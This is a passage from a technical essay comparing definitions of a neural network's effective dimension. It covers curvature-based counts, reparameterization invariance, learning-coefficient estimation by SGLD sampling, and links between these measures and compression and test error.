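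$$c\,(1+\varepsilon\Lambda)^p\;\kappa^{\,d_{\text{box}}/2}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{16\pi M^2\varepsilon^2\ln n}{B^2\gamma}\Big).$$

The factors in front of the exponential bound the number of boxes, and the exponential bounds the probability of failure in each box. $M$ bounds how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and $\Lambda$ bounds how fast the logarithm of the Fisher matrix can change. $B$ is the range of the loss, $p$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ is a constant that depends on $p$.

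Abbas and colleagues evaluated this bound for a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters and a box-counting dimension of 25,285, taking $n=10^6$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $M=B=1$. They report that its logarithm is −91,345, which would make a large gap practically impossible. The formula doesn't give that result. With those values, the number of boxes contributes about +44,800 to the logarithm and the exponential contributes −0.23, so the bound on the probability is far above 1 and therefore uninformative. The gap in question is only 0.0007, and even for one fixed network, a million examples can leave a sampling error of about 0.0005.

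In *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (2024), Datres, Leonardi and colleagues object to the theorem's assumptions. The condition on $\Lambda$ requires every eigenvalue to stay above some positive floor, because the logarithm of an eigenvalue goes to minus infinity as the eigenvalue goes to zero. Overparameterized networks violate this condition, and ReLU networks always do, because each hidden unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the output. The 2020 paper acknowledges that ordinary neural networks often lack a full-rank Fisher matrix and describes a modified bound for them.

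Their two-scale version needs only the Fisher matrix itself to change smoothly, not its logarithm. It mixes a box-counting dimension with the raw parameter count:

$$d_{\text{two-scale}}=\zeta\,p+(1-\zeta)\,d'_{\text{box}}.$$

Here $d'_{\text{box}}$ is a slight variant of the earlier dimension. The proof requires $\zeta$ to be at least 2/3, so a network with 150 million parameters has a two-scale dimension of at least 100 million, whatever its spectrum. Datres and colleagues also say they can guarantee an informative bound only when there are enough examples for the model to be underparameterized. Their bound therefore avoids the objection mostly by counting parameters again.

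### Degrees of freedom of a fitted predictor

Statisticians often count parameters by looking at a model's predictions instead of its curvature. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x)\,y_i.$$

For example, a method that averages the five nearest training examples gives each of them a weight of 1/5. The degrees of freedom are the sum of $s_i(x_i)$, where $s_i(x_i)$ is how much the prediction for example $i$ moves when we change its label. With five nearest neighbors, each example contributes 1/5, so 100 examples give 20 degrees of freedom. The total equals the number of parameters for ordinary linear regression, and the soft count for linear regression with a penalty on the weights.

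John Moody applied this idea to nonlinear networks in 1992. For squared error with noise variance $\sigma^2$, he found that test error exceeds training error by about $2\sigma^2N/n$ on average, where $N$ is the effective number of parameters. Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, covers models that don't match the process that produced the data. It replaces the number of parameters with the trace of $H^{-1}C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. If the model is correct, $C$ equals $H$ and the trace is the number of parameters.

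Neither is easy to apply to a large network. $H$ has no inverse when some directions are exactly flat, so we have to add a resolution $z$ to its eigenvalues. If a network trained with squared error fits every example perfectly, all of those gradients are zero, so $C$ computed from the training data is also zero. The effective number of parameters is then zero, no matter how much noise the network has memorized.

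Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, use a version that works on new inputs. They replace $s_i(x_i)$ with the squared length of the whole weight vector, averaged over any chosen set of inputs and multiplied by $n$. On the training inputs of a penalized linear model, this becomes

$$\sum_k\Big(\frac{h_k}{h_k+z}\Big)^2.$$

Squaring the scores reduces the tail's influence. At $h_1/z=10^6$, the count is 785 for $s=2$, half the soft count. For $s=1$, it is about 993,000, while the soft count is 5.0 million.

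The choice of inputs matters most when a model fits its training data exactly. Suppose a model perfectly predicts the label of its only training example. The label's weight in that prediction is 1, so the count is 1. At a new input where the label's weight is only 0.5, the count is 0.25.

This bears on double descent, the pattern in which test error falls, rises as the model becomes just able to fit its training data, and then falls again as the model grows. Curth and colleagues reproduced well-known examples of it with 10,000 handwritten digits. In linear regression on random features, the count on training inputs reached $n$ and stayed there as they added more features, while the count on test inputs fell. When they plotted test error against the test-input count, the second descent folded back and left an ordinary U-shaped curve. They got the same result for decision trees and boosting.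 The horizontal axis of the original tree plot had combined two ways of making a model bigger, first adding leaves to one tree and then adding more trees.

They criticize MacKay's count because it doesn't decrease in linear regression once there are more parameters than examples, so it can't explain the second descent there. I find no way to avoid this problem with the soft count, because it is measured on the training inputs and approaches $n$ as $z$ goes to zero.

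The weights of a tree also depend on the labels, since the labels determine where the tree splits. The formula treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out this part of the fitting. The problem is worse for deep networks, which Curth and colleagues left for future work. Measuring how a network's predictions respond to its labels would require repeatedly changing labels and retraining.

### Training in a random subspace

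Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed a more experimental measure in 2018. Freeze a network at its starting parameters $\theta_0$, choose a random matrix $P$ with $d$ columns, and train only the $d$ numbers in $v$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pv.$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which training reaches a chosen performance, usually 90% of what ordinary training achieves. It was roughly 750 for a digit classifier with about 200,000 parameters. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues later used the method to fine-tune language models already trained on large amounts of text. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, they reached 90% of full performance by training about 200 numbers.

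This is appealing because it requires no Hessian and no quadratic approximation. But it does contain a resolution, hidden in the 90%. We can see this on a quadratic loss. If training starts at distance $t_k$ from the minimum along the $k$-th eigenvector, a standard approximation for random projections says that the best point in a $d$-dimensional random subspace still has an excess loss of

$$\frac z2\sum_k\frac{h_k t_k^2}{h_k+z},\qquad\text{where } N(z)=d.$$

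So the dimension needed is a soft count, and the loss we will tolerate sets $z$. Suppose the starting distance is the same in every direction and we want to remove 90% of the excess loss. We need about 14 dimensions for $s=2$, but 49 million for $s=1$, because much of the loss lies in the tail. Removing 99% takes about 149 dimensions for $s=2$ and about 136 million for $s=1$.

The numbers for real networks could be small even if their spectra aren't steep. Starting distances differ between directions, and reaching 90% of full accuracy may require removing much less than 90% of the loss. Aghajanyan's networks also started from pretrained weights that already contained most of what the task required, so the count of 200 applies to fine-tuning and not to the whole model.

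### Why the answers differ so much

For the same spectrum of 150 million eigenvalues, with the top one set to 1, the definitions give:

| Definition | $s=1$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 150 million | 150 million |
| Random subspace, 90% of loss removed | 49 million | 14 |
| Soft count, $z=10^{-6}$ | 5.0 million | 1,570 |
| Squared-weight degrees of freedom, $z=10^{-6}$ | 993,000 | 785 |
| Box-counting, $\kappa=10^6$ | 435,000 | 227 |
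| Participation ratio | 229 | 2.5 |
| Trace over top eigenvalue | 19 | 1.6 |

If the spectrum had 50 equal eigenvalues and the rest were zero, all seven definitions would give about 50 (the random subspace would need 45 dimensions, since it may leave a tenth of the loss). The definitions disagree because the spectrum decays gradually. With $s=1$, each tenfold range of ranks holds the same total curvature, so the count depends on whether a definition includes the last few ranges.

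The right count depends on what we want to know. The soft count and the degrees of freedom have the clearest link to fitting noise. The participation ratio is a reasonable summary of how many directions dominate the total curvature, but it is a stretch to call it the number of parameters a network uses, because for $s=2$ it is only 2.5 in a model with 150 million parameters.

### The reparameterization objection

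A further problem is that all the curvature-based counts except rank can change even when the function the network computes does not. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised this problem against measures of flatness. As in the network that computes $ab$, multiplying the weights going into a ReLU layer by a positive number $c$ and dividing the weights coming out of it by $c$ changes the Hessian but not the function. This divides the curvature among the incoming weights by $c^2$ and multiplies the curvature among the outgoing weights by $c^2$.

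A small network with ten inputs, one ReLU hidden unit and one output shows how this affects the counts. There are ten equally common examples, each with a different input set to 1 and the rest set to 0. The ten incoming weights are all $c$, the outgoing weight is $1/c$, and every target is 1, so the fit is exact for any $c>0$. With squared error, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of $c^2+1/(10c^2)$, nine of $1/(10c^2)$, and one of zero.

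| $c$ | Largest eigenvalue | Next nine | Rank | Soft count, $z=0.1$ | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.01 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 100.001 | 0.001 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

These three networks make the same prediction for every input, so they generalize equally well. Yet by the soft count, one uses ten parameters and another uses one.

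Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can change the spectrum even more freely in deep networks. If we shrink every layer except the one with the fewest parameters, and enlarge that one to compensate, we can make nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues as large as we like. The number that may stay small is at most the enlarged layer's parameter count. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) demonstrates on a two-layer ReLU network that rescaling can change the spectrum without changing the predictions.

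The objection also applies to any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian in the new coordinates is $J^\top HJ$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. Because $J$ is invertible, the rank stays the same, but every nonzero eigenvalue can change.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) replies that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the same argument would count against training by gradient descent. I don't think this settles the matter, because people want an effective dimension for comparing networks. Gradient descent behaves differently after a rescaling, but it can still work because it never has to compare the size of the gradient in two different networks.

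A better reply is to fix a prior. Under a Gaussian prior with the same width for every weight, the three small networks aren't equally probable, because their squared weights add up to about 100, 11 and 1,000. A slight penalty on the weights would drive training to $c\approx0.56$, where this sum is smallest, and the soft count would be 7.7. In principle this removes the freedom to rescale, but it works only if training runs long enough for the penalty to balance the layers, and the prior still needs to be justified.

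Another approach is to measure each weight relative to the size of its layer. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weight vector. Rescaling a layer by $c$ divides its curvature by $c^2$ and multiplies its squared length by $c^2$, so the product stays the same. We can extend this to the whole matrix of the small network by multiplying each row and column by the length of the corresponding layer's weights. The eigenvalues are then 2, nine 1s and 0 for every $c$, so the soft count at $z=0.1$ is always 9.1.

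Normalizing whole layers doesn't account for rescaling individual hidden units within a layer. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) handles this by first converting the network to a standard form, which is the same for all networks related by such rescalings. However, different standard forms would give different counts.

The third option is to build the invariance into the definition. *Fisher Width* (Vu, 2026) starts with a set of possible parameter changes, stretches it according to the Fisher matrix, and measures its average extent in random directions. When the coordinates change, the set changes with them, so the width stays the same. But we have to choose the set, just as MacKay has to choose a prior. If we use the same ball for each of the three small networks, their widths will differ. Vu also assumes that the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues, which rules out ReLU networks.

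Rescaling within a single layer is less of a problem for concentration measures, because it multiplies all the eigenvalues of that layer's Hessian by the same number, which cancels when we compute shares. Zhang and colleagues rely on this cancellation but note that it fails for the network as a whole.

Rank is the only spectral measure that is invariant to rescaling without further choices, and it is also the only one that takes the same value for $s=1$ and $s=2$.

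| Definition | Formula | Choice that sets the scale | Same after rescaling layers? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero $h_k$ | none in theory, a threshold in practice | yes, at a minimum | the full matrix at high precision, so small networks only |
| Soft count | $\sum_k h_k/(h_k+z)$ | $z$ | only in normalized coordinates | one Lanczos run |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_k h_k)^2/\sum_k h_k^2$ | none | only for one layer at a time | a few dozen matrix-vector products |
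| Trace over top | $\sum_k h_k/h_1$ | none | only for one layer at a time | a few dozen matrix-vector products |
| Rényi count | $(\sum_k\rho_k^\alpha)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ | the order $\alpha$ | only for one layer at a time | one Lanczos run; low orders need the tail |
| Box-counting | $\sum_k\ln(1+\kappa f_k)/\ln\kappa$ | the number of examples and $\gamma$ | no, only if all the $f_k$ change by one factor | the whole spectrum at many parameter settings, usually with K-FAC |
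| Degrees of freedom | $\sum_i s_i(x_i)$ | any penalty used in fitting | yes, if the fitted predictions respond to labels in the same way | cheap for linear models, repeated retraining for networks |
| Intrinsic dimension | smallest $d$ that reaches the target | the target performance | no | one training run for each $d$ tried |

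## What does the learning coefficient count that curvature misses?

The learning coefficient, written λ, describes how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as we require a lower loss. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameter values can produce the same function. Like rank, it doesn't require choosing a resolution and stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, but it also depends on how the loss rises in directions where the Hessian is zero.

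### Volume near a minimum

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$. As Levine explains in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), for a broad class of smooth losses this volume follows

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1}\qquad\text{as }\varepsilon\to0.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. A larger λ means the volume shrinks faster, so the data constrain the parameters more tightly. Three losses, each with two parameters, show what determines λ.

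For $u^2+v^2$, the region is a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and area $\pi\varepsilon$, so λ is 1, or ½ per parameter. Whenever the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, λ is half the number of parameters.

For $u^2+v^4$, $u$ can still range over about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but $v$ can range over about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is much wider when $\varepsilon$ is small. The area is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, so λ is ¾.

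The loss $u^2v^2$ is zero on both axes. Up to a constant factor, it is the loss of the earlier network that computes $ab$ when the target is 0. In the square from −1 to 1, the low-loss region is a cross around the axes, with λ = ½ and $m=2$.

| Loss | Area with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ | λ | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 2, 2 |
| $u^2+v^4$ | about $3.5\,\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | ¾ | 2, 0 |
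| $u^2v^2$ | $4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\big)$ | ½ | 0, 0 |

Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the area 100 times smaller for $u^2+v^2$, 32 times smaller for $u^2+v^4$ and only 6 times smaller for $u^2v^2$. At the origin, $u^2+v^4$ has the same Hessian as $u^2$ alone, and $u^2v^2$ has the same Hessian as a loss that is flat everywhere.

That last failure is specific to the origin. Near $u=1$, $v=0$, the loss $u^2v^2$ is close to $v^2$. The Hessian at that point has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and half its rank gives the correct λ of ½. More generally, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) prove in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that if the derivative of the predictions with respect to the parameters has the same rank throughout a neighborhood, λ is exactly half that rank. So λ can differ from half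 the rank only at points where the rank is lower than it is nearby.

### Bounds from the Hessian's rank

If the Hessian at a minimum has rank $r$ and the model has $p$ parameters, then

$$\frac r2\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac r2+\frac{p-r}4 .$$

The lower bound holds because each curved direction contributes ½. The upper bound holds because a direction with no curvature contributes at most ¼. Along such a direction, the loss cannot start with a cubic term, because it would then fall on one side and the point would not be a minimum, so it rises no faster than a fourth power. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves a tighter upper bound for networks whose activation function is a power, by leaving the architecture's symmetries out of the parameter count.

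For $u^2+v^4$, the rank is 1 and the bounds are ½ and ¾. For $u^2v^2$ at the origin, the rank is 0 and the bounds are 0 and ½. In both cases λ equals the upper bound, but for other losses it is lower. Graziani gives the example of a single neuron that computes $b(ax)^k$. If the target is zero, the Hessian at the origin is zero for every $k$, yet λ is $1/(2k)$, which is ¼ for $k=2$ and 0.1 for $k=5$.

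The bounds are far apart for a large network. If a network has 150 million parameters and a rank of one million, λ could be anywhere from 500,000 to about 38 million. A Lanczos run can't measure the rank of a network that large. An exact power-law spectrum has full rank, so λ would be 75 million for any decay exponent.

### Exact values for small networks

To compute λ exactly, mathematicians look for new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers, as $u^2v^2$ already is. Such coordinates always exist, but finding them is practical only for small or highly structured models.

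Deep linear networks, which are linear networks with two or more layers, are the main large example. The earlier network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs has λ = 30 when the target matrix has rank 3. This is half the Hessian's rank of 60 at an exact fit, as we would expect where that rank is constant.

The learning coefficient λ can change with the target. For example, a network that multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices has 800 parameters. Its λ is 200 if the target is an invertible matrix, but 150 if the target and both matrices are zero. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ that covers many smooth activation functions. The bound matches the known values for networks with one input, but it gives 200 in the zero-target example, which is a third too high.

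Other exact results are also limited to particular kinds of network. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers deep linear networks and three-layer ReLU networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters, including deep networks that reuse one small weight matrix in every layer. The algorithm needs a polynomial with the same λ as the loss, and nobody has a general way to find one for ordinary networks.

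### Free energy and the cost of complexity

Bayesian statistics explains why this exponent matters. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the evidence, which averages the probability of the $n$ training examples over the prior $\varphi$:

$$F_n=-\ln\int e^{-nL(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta\;\approx\;nL_0+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n,$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest loss. The factor $e^{-nL}$ nearly eliminates parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. The parameters that survive occupy a volume of roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of this volume is $\lambda\ln n$.

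We can apply the formula to each minimum separately, and the one with the lowest total gets most of the posterior probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.31 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution's better fit lowers its total by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, but its larger λ raises it by 40 × ln(10,000) ≈ 368, so the simple solution has the lower total. With 100,000 examples, the reduction is 1,000 and the increase is 461, so the complex solution has the lower total. The favored solution changes near 43,000 examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes such reversals as phase transitions.

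This reasoning applies to a Bayesian posterior, for which Watanabe also proved a link between λ and test error. Levine says a central open question is whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

The formula also leaves out every term that stops growing with $n$, including the one that contains curvature. If a minimum has 1,000 curved directions, then λ is 500 and its term adds about 6,900 to the free energy with a million examples. Multiplying the curvature in every direction by 100 adds another 2,300 without changing λ. It can take an unrealistic amount of data before this omitted difference becomes negligible.

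### Estimating λ by sampling

Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed the estimator that most studies of large networks use. Its idea is to let the parameters wander near the trained network and record how much the loss rises. The parameters $\theta$ should visit each point near the trained values $\theta^*$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big[-\tau L(\theta)-\tfrac a2\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big].$$

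The inverse temperature $\tau$, usually written as $n\beta$ in papers, controls how strongly the samples concentrate in regions of low loss. The second term keeps the samples near the trained network by acting like a Gaussian prior with precision $a$, centered on $\theta^*$.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from $\theta^*$, it repeats the step

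$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac\eta2\big[\tau\nabla L(\theta)+a(\theta-\theta^*)\big]+\sqrt\eta\,\xi,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and the gradient comes from a small batch of data. The bracketed terms pull the parameters back while the noise pushes them outward. After discarding an initial stretch, we average the loss over the remaining steps to get $\bar L$, and compute

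$$\hat\lambda=\tau\,\big(\bar L-L(\theta^*)\big).$$

This follows from the volume law. If the volume with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, then the amount of parameter space at excess loss $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Multiplying by the sampling weight $e^{-\tau\varepsilon}$ gives a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/\tau$, so the average rise in loss times $\tau$ is $\lambda$.

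### For a quadratic loss, the estimate is half the soft count

Now suppose that the loss is exactly quadratic. Along the $k$-th eigenvector, the samples follow a Gaussian with precision $\tau h_k+a$, so the squared displacement averages $1/(\tau h_k+a)$. The average rise in loss is $\tfrac12h_k$ times that. Multiplying by $\tau$ and adding up the directions gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_k\frac{\tau h_k}{\tau h_k+a}=\frac12\sum_k\frac{h_k}{h_k+z},\qquad z=\frac a\tau .$$

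Ji and colleagues point out that this is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters. Here the resolution $z$ is the ratio of the tether's strength to the inverse temperature.

In the strict limit, as $\tau$ goes to infinity, every direction with positive curvature contributes ½ and the estimate equals half the rank. On a power-law spectrum, a practical estimate can be nowhere near that limit. For the earlier example with 150 million parameters and a top eigenvalue of 1, the estimates are:

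| $\tau/a$ | $\hat\lambda$ for $s=1$ | $\hat\lambda$ for $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 48,000 | 78 |
| $10^6$ | 2.5 million | 785 |
| Strict limit | 75 million | 75 million |

Ji and colleagues saw this dependence in the measured spectra of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They examined each attention head and MLP block separately. As $\tau/a$ increased from $10^4$ to $10^6$, the quadratic estimate grew about 16-fold, roughly as the 0.6 power of $\tau/a$.

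The estimator can still detect directions that the soft count misses. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12hv^2+v^4$ with $h=10^{-6}$, and take $\tau=10^4$ and $a=1$. The quadratic formula gives this direction a contribution of 0.005, but the true contribution is about 0.25 because the fourth-power term limits how far the samples spread. The quadratic term dominates only when $\tau$ is well above $10^{12}$, where the contribution rises to ½. Whether such directions matter in practice depends on the network. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that estimates confined to the region of unchanged predictions were almost entirely quadratic.

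Learning coefficient estimates converge especially slowly for losses with a multiplicity above 1. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) derives exact finite-temperature values for $u^2v^2$. With $\tau=10^4$ and a loose tether, a perfect sampler gives 0.43 instead of 0.5. By Cai's formula, reaching 0.49 would take $\tau$ of about $10^{41}$.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) suggests correcting for this by estimating λ at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against $1/\ln\tau$, and extending a straight line to $1/\ln\tau = 0$. This is reasonable for a loss like $u^2v^2$, where the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln\tau$, but it fails for a long power-law tail. With $a=1$, a line through the table's two estimates for $s=1$ gives 7.4 million, a tenth of the correct limit.

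### How accurate are the samplers?

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which λ is known exactly. Every sampler estimated λ correctly on average at some step size. Plain SGLD was the least convenient, because a substantial fraction of its runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate.

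Two samplers that rescale each parameter's steps, as the optimizers Adam and RMSProp do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. They also ranked networks by λ more reliably, which is often all researchers need when they follow one network through training. At the minima with the smallest λ, plain SGLD underestimated λ. At more typical minima, tested in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, SGLD was accurate and the rescaled samplers overestimated λ.

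These results show that sampling can recover λ in a large model, but they are probably optimistic for ordinary networks. A deep linear network that fits its target exactly has many directions in which changing the weights has no effect at all, and Hitchcock and Hoogland generated the weights to be numerically well behaved. That should leave a clearer gap between zero and nonzero curvatures than a language model has. They could also check each step size against the known value of λ.

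Some sampling failures are hard to notice when the correct answer is unknown. When Hitchcock and Hoogland sampled one attention head of a small language model, plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but wrong estimates. They recommend the RMSProp version partly because its failures were easier to notice. When its steps were too large, the loss spiked or the sampler produced invalid numbers.

Existing theory offers little help because the usual proofs that SGLD converges assume the gradient does not grow too fast. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with at least two layers violate this assumption.

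The step size also biases the estimate of λ. For the loss $u^2$, where λ is 0.5, Cai's formula gives 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that step size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of this bias in the general case as an open problem.

A power-law spectrum makes the step size harder to choose. As in gradient descent, the steepest direction limits the step size, and plain SGLD diverges if $\eta\tau h_1$ exceeds about 4. In the flattest directions, only the tether pulls the parameters back, and they need about $2/(\eta a)$ steps to settle. Together, these constraints mean that a run with resolution $z$ needs at least about $h_1/(2z)$ steps, or 500,000 if $z$ is a million times smaller than the top eigenvalue. A shorter run will undercount the tail. Rescaling each parameter's steps can ease the conflict between steep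 and flat directions, which may be part of why the adaptive samplers did better.

The samples can also stray too far. Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A tether strong enough to prevent this determined the samples almost entirely, so the loss had little influence on them.

### Correcting for noise

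The estimator subtracts the loss at the trained parameters, which makes sense only if they are at a minimum. Partway through training they usually are not, and the samples can drift to parameters with lower loss. The estimate can then be negative, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. Cai trained five small networks on handwritten digits and got an average estimate of about −3,200 after the first pass through the data.

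In 2019, Toru Imai proposed an alternative that does not need this starting loss. The gamma distribution above has variance $\lambda/\tau^2$, so we can estimate λ by multiplying the variance of the loss by $\tau^2$. But measuring the loss on small batches adds noise, and multiplying by $\tau^2$ magnifies it.

Cai's correction, called SIVE, measures the loss on several batches without moving the parameters. Any variation among those measurements must be noise, so SIVE can estimate it and subtract it. In a test on $u^2$ with artificial noise, the uncorrected variance method gave 6.8 and the corrected one gave 0.58. The excess over 0.5 is close to what the step size alone would cause.

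The correction changed the apparent course of training in the digit networks:

| Passes through the data | Uncorrected variance estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 559 | 228 |

In all five networks, the uncorrected estimate fell throughout, while the corrected one fell and then rose. But the late rise is not good evidence that λ itself increased. A sloping loss produces a positive variance even without curvature, and the rise disappeared when Cai adjusted for the slope. The size of the rise also depended on the strength of the tether. SIVE removes noise from the loss measurements, but it can't correct a sampler that visits the wrong places.

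### Do the estimates track how far a model can be compressed?

If many parameter settings work almost equally well, we should be able to store the parameters less precisely. Urdshals and colleagues turn this into a prediction. Suppose we round every weight to a grid with spacing $g$. Each cell of the grid has volume $g^p$, and to keep the loss increase below $\varepsilon$, a cell should be no larger than the region of acceptable parameters, whose volume is about $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The number of bits per weight is then about

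$$\log_2\frac1g\approx\frac\lambda p\,\log_2\frac1\varepsilon .$$

They tested the connection on training checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of grid levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ over a large range of training, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The fits exclude some checkpoints.

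The correlation is striking, but it doesn't confirm the formula. The formula predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported lines are for the number itself. The predicted and reported magnitudes are also far apart. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and an estimated λ of 300, the formula gives 0.00000004 bits per weight for the largest model. Even the largest possible λ, half the number of parameters, would give only half a bit. The formula drops constants that would matter at such a large $\varepsilon$, so λ alone should not determine compressibility in this experiment.

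Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates, which are in the hundreds, are unrealistic for models of this size. Their settings, $a=300$ and $\tau=30$, may partly explain this. Under the quadratic formula, they give a resolution of $z=10$, so only directions with a curvature of about 10 or more would contribute most of their maximum ½ to the estimate. This comparison is rough, because the sampler rescaled its steps and ran for only 100 or 200 of them, but it suggests that the estimates mostly reflect the steepest directions, not the strict λ.

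Urdshals and colleagues got weaker results with other forms of compression. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the estimated λ rose, but in the largest model it leveled off late in training. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with λ.

Training time is a further problem because the estimated λ and the number of levels needed both rise steadily during training in all but the smallest models, along similar curves. Any quantity that rises smoothly during training could therefore show a similar correlation. A stronger test would check whether, among models trained for the same number of steps, those with lower estimates of λ tolerate coarser rounding.

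## What does theory say about effective dimension and test error?

Theorems link effective dimension to test error in three settings: linear regression with a penalty on the weights, bounds on the error of randomly perturbed networks, and Bayesian prediction. The definition of effective dimension differs in each setting, and none of the settings quite matches how people train networks.

### Ridge regression

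Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. The Hessian is the correlation matrix of the inputs. Suppose the labels come from a true linear function plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $t_k$ be the true weight along the Hessian's $k$-th eigenvector.

Without a penalty, the estimate of $t_k$ is right on average and has variance $\sigma^2/(nh_k)$. Adding a penalty of strength $z$ multiplies each estimate by its soft-count score, $h_k/(h_k+z)$, which shrinks the noise but also the true weight. An error along direction $k$ changes the predictions in proportion to $h_k$, so the expected squared error on new data exceeds $\sigma^2$ by

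$$\underbrace{\sum_k h_kt_k^2\Big(\frac{z}{h_k+z}\Big)^2}_{\text{bias}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_k\Big(\frac{h_k}{h_k+z}\Big)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The variance, which is the error from fitting noise, equals $\sigma^2/n$ times the squared-score version of the soft count. For a power-law spectrum with $s$ above 1, this version is $1-1/s$ times the soft count, or half of it when $s=2$. The variance formula is exact if new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, and it is a good approximation for freshly drawn inputs while the soft count is far below $n$.

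If the true weights match the prior that the penalty implies, the excess test error is proportional to the soft count $N(z)$. Each $t_k$ is then a random draw with variance $\sigma^2/(nz)$, and the bias and variance add up to exactly $\sigma^2N(z)/n$. With 157 effective parameters and 10,000 examples, the excess error is 1.6% of the noise variance. This is the most direct link between effective dimension and test error, but it depends on an assumption about the target.

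### The target matters as much as the count

For a spectrum with $h_1=1$ and $s=2$, a penalty of $z=0.0001$, noise variance 1 and 10,000 examples, the variance term is about 0.008 whatever the target is. The bias depends on the target. If the signal (the variance of the true function across inputs) is 1, the bias is 0.00000001 when the target lies along the top eigenvector and 0.98 when it lies along the 1,000th, where the curvature is a hundredth of $z$. In the second case the model has learned almost nothing, although both models have the same effective dimension by every spectral definition.

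Statisticians describe this alignment with a source condition, which limits how slowly the target's signal can fall with rank. Suppose that $h_kt_k^2$ is proportional to $k^{-\beta}$, and let $M=(h_1/z)^{1/s}$ be the number of directions with curvature above $z$. Ridge regression misses most of the signal beyond rank $M$, which adds up to roughly $M^{-(\beta-1)}$. The variance grows in proportion to $M/n$. Choosing $z$ to balance the two gives

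$$M\propto n^{1/\beta},\qquad \text{excess error}\propto n^{-(1-1/\beta)}.$$

With a hundred times as much data, the results are:

| Source exponent $\beta$ | Excess error shrinks by a factor of | Best count grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
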